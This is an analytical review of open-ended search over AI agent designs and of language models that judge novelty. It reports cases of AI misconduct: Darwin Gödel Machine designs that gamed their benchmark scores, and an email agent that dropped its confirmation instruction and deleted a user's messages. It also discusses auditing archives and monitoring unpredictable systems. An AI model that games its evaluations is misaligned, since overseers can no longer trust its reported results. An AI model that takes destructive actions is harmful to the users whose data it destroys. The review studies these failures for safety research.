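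Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what the experimenter wants and what the search rewards. In an ordinary search the two are close, as when someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is a guess about which pressures will eventually lead to something good. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and produced human intelligence without selecting for it directly. They compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, who sets the incentives but doesn't design the products.

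Ecoffet and colleagues think some control may be possible. People bred friendly dogs from wolves, and breeding tame foxes took only about 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to solve one problem, the toads caused ecological havoc without solving it. Ecoffet and colleagues describe much of the existing evidence as inconclusive and offer few confident recommendations.

Their argument applies most strongly to pure novelty search, where scores don't affect selection. It applies less well to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rarely builds on low-scoring designs and so pursues its goal fairly directly.

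Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make the stronger claim that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable. They define an open-ended system by two conditions, which compare an observer's average error in predicting what the system will produce. The conditions use three points in time, *t* < *t*′ < *t*\*.

- The system is novel if, for every *t* and *t*′, there is a later *t*\* whose product is harder to predict than the one at *t*′, for an observer who stopped learning at *t*.
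- The system is learnable if an observer who kept watching until *t*′ predicts the product at *t*\* better than one who stopped at *t*.

Any system that meets the first condition is unpredictable by definition. The second condition softens this conclusion, because it means that someone who keeps watching will get better at predicting. The definition therefore supports continued monitoring more than it supports the idea that monitoring is hopeless. It also doesn't imply that the surprising products will be harmful.

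A search that stops after 80 children isn't fully open-ended in this sense. Sheth and colleagues note that many systems lie between the two extremes, and they expect partly adaptive ones to have weaker forms of the same risks. They also point out that a safety check made early in a search may not cover what the search produces later. This concern is reasonable for agent archives, because a design in generation 60 can have tools that no design in generation 5 had.

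The examples of real failures are less convincing as evidence about diversity. In one, an agent managing a user's email lost an instruction to ask for confirmation and started deleting messages. The failure is serious, but the agent was running a long task, and nothing in the account involves a novelty reward or an archive of designs.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form an unavoidable three-way trade-off, so that improving two makes the third worse. Their example is a fast-growing collection of agent add-ons that contained many security flaws. The trade-off is plausible, but the example doesn't establish it, because rapid growth alone could explain the flaws.

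### Auditing the archive

One reply to worries about these behaviours is that people can inspect an archive. Sakana AI says that the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a traceable record of every change, and that this record helped its researchers catch gamed scores quickly. The experiments also ran in isolated environments under human supervision, with strict limits on web access.

A record like this is especially useful once someone has found a problem. If design F turns out to have gamed its score, the family tree shows which designs descend from it and need retesting. A person can also read 80 sets of code changes in a reasonable time. A much longer search would need help from automatic checks, and Sheth and colleagues suggest running cheap monitors on every product and sending only suspicious products to more expensive reviewers.

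But the record of what changed doesn't necessarily explain why the behaviour changed. Sheth and colleagues argue that small early differences in an open-ended process can have large effects later, which makes results hard to reproduce or trace to a cause. A typical change in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run broke almost as many tasks as it repaired, and a reviewer would have struggled to predict which ones from the code alone.

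Auditing also happens only after the behaviour has occurred. Ecoffet and colleagues discuss the harder problem of finding good candidates without ever running a dangerous one, such as a robot controller that damages the robot. The archive can't help with this if the search runs every child before anyone reads its code. Isolation can limit the damage. Sakana AI itself says that detecting this kind of gaming isn't enough and that preventing it needs more work.

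### Diversity as a way to find failures

The other reply is that searching for variety can make AI systems safer. Sheth and colleagues discuss research that uses open-ended methods to produce varied attacks on a model, so that developers find its weaknesses before others do. They consider this an important benefit and recommend such testing, but answer that a process that finds more failures can also produce failures that are harder to predict.

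The two positions are compatible because the value of an odd candidate depends on what the researchers do with the archive. Someone testing a model wants strange cases and can keep every one of them in isolation. An odd candidate is a risk, though, for someone who has to choose a design from the archive and trust it as a coding agent at work.

Searches that follow only the score also find failures. In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to look for software that would stop aircraft safely on a carrier. The search quickly found a simulator bug that made terrible braking look perfect. Lehman and colleagues report that this led to ideas about using evolution to test software. Finding hidden faults therefore doesn't require a reward for novelty, though such a reward may help find more kinds of faults.

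### Does diversity cause more unwanted behaviour?

The obvious test is to run the same search with and without a diversity criterion and count the unwanted behaviours in each. None of the studies discussed so far reports such a comparison, though one may exist elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine by their benchmark scores. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed safety experiments but didn't run any, and Sheth and colleagues argued from definitions and incidents.

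Lehman and colleagues collected cases of programs satisfying a rule in unintended ways, and most came from searches that followed a score. So dropping the diversity criterion wouldn't eliminate the problem. These cases can't show which method is worse, because scores were the most common way to guide such searches, and researchers probably sent in their funniest stories rather than a representative sample.

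A search that puts less weight on the score may give less of an advantage to a design that games it. But a search that tries a wider range of designs may have more chances to find a loophole, and one that stores every design keeps the loophole available. A fair comparison should therefore count how often each search produces a design that games the score separately from how often it builds on one.

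Two of the tests that Ecoffet and colleagues suggest would be useful starting points. In one, a MAP-Elites search has to find good solutions for a list of wanted niches without finding any for a list of unwanted ones. In the other, a novelty search has to find as many new behaviours as possible without testing a robot that hits a wall. To adapt either test to agents, researchers would need a way to recognise unwanted behaviour without relying on the score, such as a second set of tasks with an independent check.

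Comparing two rules would also take many designs. If 5 percent of children misbehaved under one rule and 10 percent under the other, detecting the difference with 80 percent power would take about 430 children per rule, or between five and six runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine's length for each. The real number would be higher because children inherit code from their parents, and ten descendants of one bad design provide much less information than ten independent failures.

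## Whether a language model can judge what is interesting

OMNI and Meta Agent Search both rely on a language model to judge what is interesting, on the theory that models have absorbed this sense from human writing. Researchers have since compared models' ratings with people's, and one group let models run a whole search using only their own judgement of what is interesting. It is hard to say which judgements are correct, though, because the formal definitions of interestingness all depend on the observer.

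### Interesting to whom

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, imagines an observer that stores everything it sees and keeps looking for patterns that let it store the same data in fewer bits. Data is interesting while the observer is still finding such patterns, and the faster the record shrinks, the more interesting the data. A dark room and a screen of white noise are both uninteresting, because the observer can already predict the first perfectly and will never find a pattern in the second.

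Suppose the observer records how three agent designs did on 60 tasks, as a string of passes and failures for each. The first design fails every task, so its record takes almost no space to store and the observer learns nothing from it. The second passes each task with a probability of one half, so its record takes about 60 bits and can't be shortened. The third passes exactly those tasks whose files fit into a single prompt. Its record looks random at first, but an observer that spots the rule needs to store little more than the rule. The third design is therefore the interesting one until the observer has learned the rule, after which any later design with the same pattern is boring too.

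Schmidhuber points out that no general method can find the shortest description of any given data. Interestingness in his sense therefore always depends on a particular observer's method of compression.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness by novelty and learnability, the two conditions that Sheth and colleagues also use. Its example is a system that designs aircraft. An engineering student finds the designs new and can learn from them, a mouse finds them new but can't learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands them but finds nothing new.

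The definition does not include interestingness. Hughes and colleagues place it in the observer's loss function, which determines which prediction errors count and therefore which features the observer cares to learn about. They add that the observer must fix this function before seeing the system, because it could otherwise ignore what the system makes and invent something novel and learnable of its own.

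Whether a series of designs is open-ended depends on the observer, as the runaway designs from the previous section show. They make 100, 200, 400 and then 800 calls per task. One observer looks only at the number of calls and always guesses that later designs will make as many as the last one it saw. Each guess is further off for later designs, and each new design it sees improves its guesses about the rest. Both conditions hold, so the series is open-ended for this observer. An observer that notices the doubling predicts the number of calls in every later design exactly, so the series is no longer novel to it.

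Neither definition requires interesting things to be useful. Schmidhuber assumes that understanding the past better will help solve external problems faster, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. People who search for agent designs want high scores, so a judge's taste is valuable to them only if it helps find high-scoring designs. Most of the tests instead measure agreement with human taste, which is easier to assess.

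### How well models agree with people

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), which introduced QDAIF, runs a quality-diversity search in which language models write new texts, rate their quality and classify them by kind. It tested the method on opinion pieces, short stories and poems, and reports that the model's feedback agreed closely with people's. This supports using a model to sort texts into niches. But a model, like a human reader, has the whole story in front of it, whereas nobody can tell which tasks an agent design will solve just by reading the design. Recognising a kind of story is also easier than deciding whether a new kind is worth having.

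A test on code is closer to agent design. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied agents that compete in data-science contests by writing a program, seeing its score and trying again. Three trained people rated 300 attempts from 0 (routine) to 4 (transformational) by how far each departed from earlier attempts in the same run. Several models then rated the attempts on the same scale. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' ratings and the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

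| Method of rating novelty | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.732 |
| GLM-5 as judge | 0.703 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 as judge | 0.700 |
| Embedding distance to the nearest earlier attempt | 0.637 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (a smaller model) as judge | 0.544 |
| Share of concepts not seen in earlier attempts | 0.508 |

The strongest judge did better than every formula, and the smallest did worse than the best formula. The human raters disagreed somewhat, which limits how well any judge could do. Bhushan and colleagues found no sign that GPT-5 rated longer programs or plans higher, or that it became less reliable later in a run. Compared with DeepSeek as a judge, GPT-5 was stricter on its own attempts than on another model's, so it didn't favour its own work.

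This is the best evidence in favour of model judges, but the raters judged only how different each attempt was from earlier ones, not whether the difference was interesting or likely to lead to anything useful.

### Picbreeder without the people

Picbreeder, the website where people bred pictures they liked, is a natural place to test taste over many generations. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilt it and replaced the users with vision-language models, which can take in pictures as well as text. Each session went like this:

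1. The model looks at 100 published pictures and either picks one to breed from or starts with random ones.
2. It picks one or more favourites for the software to breed from, as the site's users did, and repeats this twenty times.
3. The model publishes one picture and gives it a title.

Periodically, a fresh copy of the model rated a sample of published pictures from 1 to 5, and the ratings helped decide which pictures later sessions saw. The researchers fixed the number of rounds at twenty because models that could choose the number published quickly and stopped. The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,000 sessions per run and six runs per setting.

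The paper compared the results with the human archive on four measures. One checks how closely the pictures come to depicting 1,824 common objects. Two measure how widely the archive spreads, one using the pictures and the other using one-sentence captions written by a model. The last measures how evenly the family tree branches. The human archive did better on most of them. People also took bigger leaps. One human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a model reached its car by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

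On their own, the models filled the archive with dozens of slight variations on the same picture. Replacing up to about a quarter of their choices with random ones made the archives more varied. The pictures still depicted the common objects about as well, though they were less sharp. With more random choices than that, the pictures became harder to recognise.

Noise had little effect on the pictures' lineage. The models kept breeding from the same few pictures, however varied the selection they were shown, and the paper calls this "stubborn favoritism". This is a reason not to let a model choose parents unaided in an archive of agent designs. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would counteract the favoritism, because it lowers a parent's chance of being selected with each working child.

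Changing the model's memory had mixed effects. A model that remembered only its previous turn depicted the common objects best. Models with a memory of ten turns published large numbers of nearly identical soda cans seen from above in several runs. Models given the full history and told to explain why each picture was new produced more varied archives than under any other memory setting, but the pictures were often abstract and busy. In this experiment, asking for novelty seems to have produced some novelty at the expense of meaning, although the instruction was combined with the longer memory, so either could be responsible.

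The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because thousands of people probably used the original site over about eight years, and a single model can't match that range of tastes. The picture and object measures also come from trained models, so they may miss things that people value or reward things that people wouldn't notice. But the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5 Pro, because it focused more on perfecting a few pictures. The larger models came closer to people in the novelty ratings in the table, but this result suggests that a more capable model doesn't automatically have better taste.

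### A model that decides what enters the archive

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) gives a model's judgement more power than Meta Agent Search does. The system searches for recommendations, each pairing an item, such as a company to buy, with a written reason for choosing it. A model compares each new recommendation with its three nearest neighbours in the archive. If the model considers it novel, the system adds it to the archive regardless of quality. Otherwise, the model compares it with its nearest neighbour, without labels, and keeps the one it judges better.

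Each run evaluated 1,000 recommendations. The archive grew throughout, but its diversity, measured as the average distance between pairs of entries, changed little after about the first 100. Ishida and colleagues think the judge kept admitting reasons that were distinct but lay within the region the archive already covered.

The flat line doesn't prove that the later entries were redundant, because if new entries scatter over the same region as the old ones, the average distance between pairs stays the same whether the archive holds 100 entries or 700. A map of the archive is more informative. When the system recommended research papers to someone at an AI start-up, the archive ended with 789 entries on average, filling about 280 of the map's 625 squares, or nearly three entries per square. A grid with one place per niche would have kept only one entry from each square.

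The judge's standard also varied with the subject. Going by the final sizes, it admitted at least three quarters of the paper recommendations as novel, but only about 7 percent of the customers suggested for an online course. The papers may really have been more varied. Still, anyone who uses such a judge on agent designs probably won't know how strict it is until they run it. If it is lenient, the archive fills with small variations, and random parent selection will mostly draw from the largest cluster of them.

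### Whether new solutions are also good ones

Bhushan and colleagues used the model judge to test whether trying something new improved an agent's score, by correlating the change in novelty from one attempt to the next with the change in performance. The correlation was between −0.03 and 0.06 for three combinations of agent and model, and −0.11 for human competitors. They also compared search strategies for the same model on three of the contests. The greedy strategy, which always builds on the top scorer, performed best.

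These numbers are weaker evidence against stepping stones than they seem. A stepping stone helps later, and a correlation between changes at the same step can't detect that. Each run also had at most ten attempts, so a detour had little time to succeed. But the detours that did occur went badly. Among the 92 attempts that were very novel and scored very poorly, 87 percent led the agent to refine the same approach, and the median gain from the next attempt was zero.

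Bhushan and colleagues also compared the agents' programs with hundreds or thousands of human ones for each contest. On the five-point scale, average novelty was 0.29 for human bronze medallists, 0.52 for silver and 0.74 for gold. GPT-5 averaged 1.42, yet only about 21 percent of its runs would have earned a medal. So the judge's ratings seem to track something that good competitors have, but a high rating doesn't guarantee a medal.

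As a check, Bhushan and colleagues rated the novelty of programs written for a different contest. These scored 2.39, well above any agent's real attempts, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents weren't simply wandering. The result also means that a search maximising this rating would do best by ignoring the task.

*ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents design computer hardware and a simulator tests the result. A model labelled 72 programs by four agents, counting a program as novel only if it did more than combine up to three known methods and adjust their settings. Only one program met this standard. It chose what to delete from a computer's cache almost at random, and it performed 0.91 times as well as the standard method. One design is too few to show that novel designs tend to perform badly, and the labels come from a single model and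 a single run per task.

The two studies tested different agents on different work, but much of their disagreement probably comes from the standard for novelty. A program can be very different from anything people submitted and still combine two familiar methods. Under the rule in *ArchEval*, it wouldn't count as novel, although supporters of archives hope that stored designs will serve as stepping stones for such combinations.

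### Three ways a judge can fail

A judge that reads only a design's description may rate the description rather than the design. In one *ArchEval* run, the design document described a simple predictor with one table, while the submitted code combined two predictors and a third component that chose between them. A judge with only the document would have rated a different design from the one submitted. In the invented archive, the meta agent could describe design B, which makes one more call than A, as a "council of reviewers". Reading the code helps, but the judge would need a record of which tasks B solved to see that it behaves almost exactly like A.

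Bhushan and colleagues' check on length rules out one superficial influence, but not others. They cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who found that automated creativity measures favour novel style over novel concepts and shift when the prompt changes slightly. Bhushan and colleagues' own judge was fairly stable when they removed parts of its prompt, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.71. A simple test for agent designs would be to rewrite a design's description without changing its code and see whether the rating changes.

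A judge may also share the meta agent's preferences. If both favour adding expert reviewers to a prompt, the meta agent will keep proposing them and the judge will keep approving them. To stop the judge from favouring its own work, Ishida and colleagues chose one from a different model family than the model that wrote the recommendations. This wouldn't help with preferences that most models share because developers train them on much of the same text. Comparing GPT-5 with DeepSeek can't reveal such preferences either. That would require comparing each judge's ratings with people's. If two judges overrated the same attempts, using both wouldn't remove their shared bias.

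Finally, the designs may adapt to the judge's preferences. Zhang and colleagues expected this when they proposed OMNI, and the Picbreeder experiment may contain an example. One version gave the models up to 1,000 different personalities by adding a line to their instructions. Its pictures had the most varied captions, but between 10 and 20 percent of them were fine-grained patterns that people can't make sense of. The researchers compare these to images made to fool a classifier, though nobody trained the models to produce them. They seem to have emerged because a model's preferences guided the selection over many successive sessions, and the same model wrote the captions.

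QD-Rec deliberately creates a similar pressure, because the program that chooses items learns from the judge's quality scores. When the judge scored quality, the full system usually did better than simpler versions. When real readers' star ratings replaced the judge's scores, all the versions did about equally well, so part of the gain may have been a better fit to the judge. But the readers had rated the books, not the written reasons, and for one reader each run went through 1,000 of only 1,117 books, which left little room for any method to stand out.

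### The reply in favour of model judges

A defender of model judges can accept all of this and still argue that the judge only has to be better than the alternatives. People can't read every design in a long search, and embedding distance agreed with people's ratings less well than the judge did. If the correlations in the table hold for agent designs and the ratings follow a normal distribution, the tenth of designs that GPT-5 rated highest would average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean in human ratings. The top tenth by embedding distance would average 1.1. The top tenth by people's own ratings would average about 1.8, so the judge would provide most of the benefit of asking people.

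Searches over agent designs also depend less on the judge than Picbreeder did. The models there had no goal, whereas a search over agent designs can identify an interesting but useless agent by testing it on a benchmark. If the judge calls a dull design interesting, the search wastes one test. Calling an interesting design dull does serious harm only if the search then discards it, as ShinkaEvolve does, so it is safer for the judge to adjust a design's chances of being selected than to reject it outright.

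Even the Picbreeder results offer some support for letting a language model judge what is interesting. In one setting, every choice within a session was random, and the models only picked the starting pictures and rated the published ones. The search still produced more recognisable pictures than a completely random one. This suggests giving the judge a small role and producing the variation some other way.

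The reply is persuasive for spotting duplicates, which is close to what Bhushan and colleagues tested. It is much weaker for choosing which designs to build on, because nobody in these studies checked whether the designs a judge preferred had better descendants.

### A test using descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine values a design by how its descendants perform, and the same standard could apply to a judge. An experiment could work like this:

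1. Collect about 85 designs from finished searches, including some with low scores. The searches should be more recent than the judge's training data, so that it can't remember which designs succeeded.
2. Show the judge each design together with the archive as it stood when that design appeared, and ask how interesting it is as a starting point.
3. Give every design the same number of descendants, for example three children and then three more from the best child.
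4. Retest the best descendant of each design on fresh tasks.
5. Check whether the judge's rating predicts that result better than the design's own score does alone.

Step 3 is necessary because designs that a search favoured have had more descendants, and so more chances of producing a good one. With 85 designs, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 after controlling for each design's own score. The experiment would need 510 new designs, which would cost about $140,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's price per child.

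A pilot could cost far less if a judge rated the sixteen agents from *Beneath the Surface*, which already have three children each. But a sample this small would reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.65 or more, and it includes no weak designs.

The full experiment could also separate the three failures. Some judges would get only a description, and others the code and the record of solved tasks. Judges from different model families and a group of people would all rate the same designs. Half of the designs would come from searches in which a judge had decided what entered the archive. If ratings predicted success only in the other half, the designs in the first half had probably adapted to the judge.

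The human ratings are most useful if the models' ratings fail to predict strong descendants. If people's ratings do predict them, better judges might solve the problem. If people's ratings also fail, being interesting, even to an expert, would be a poor guide to which agent designs are worth building on.
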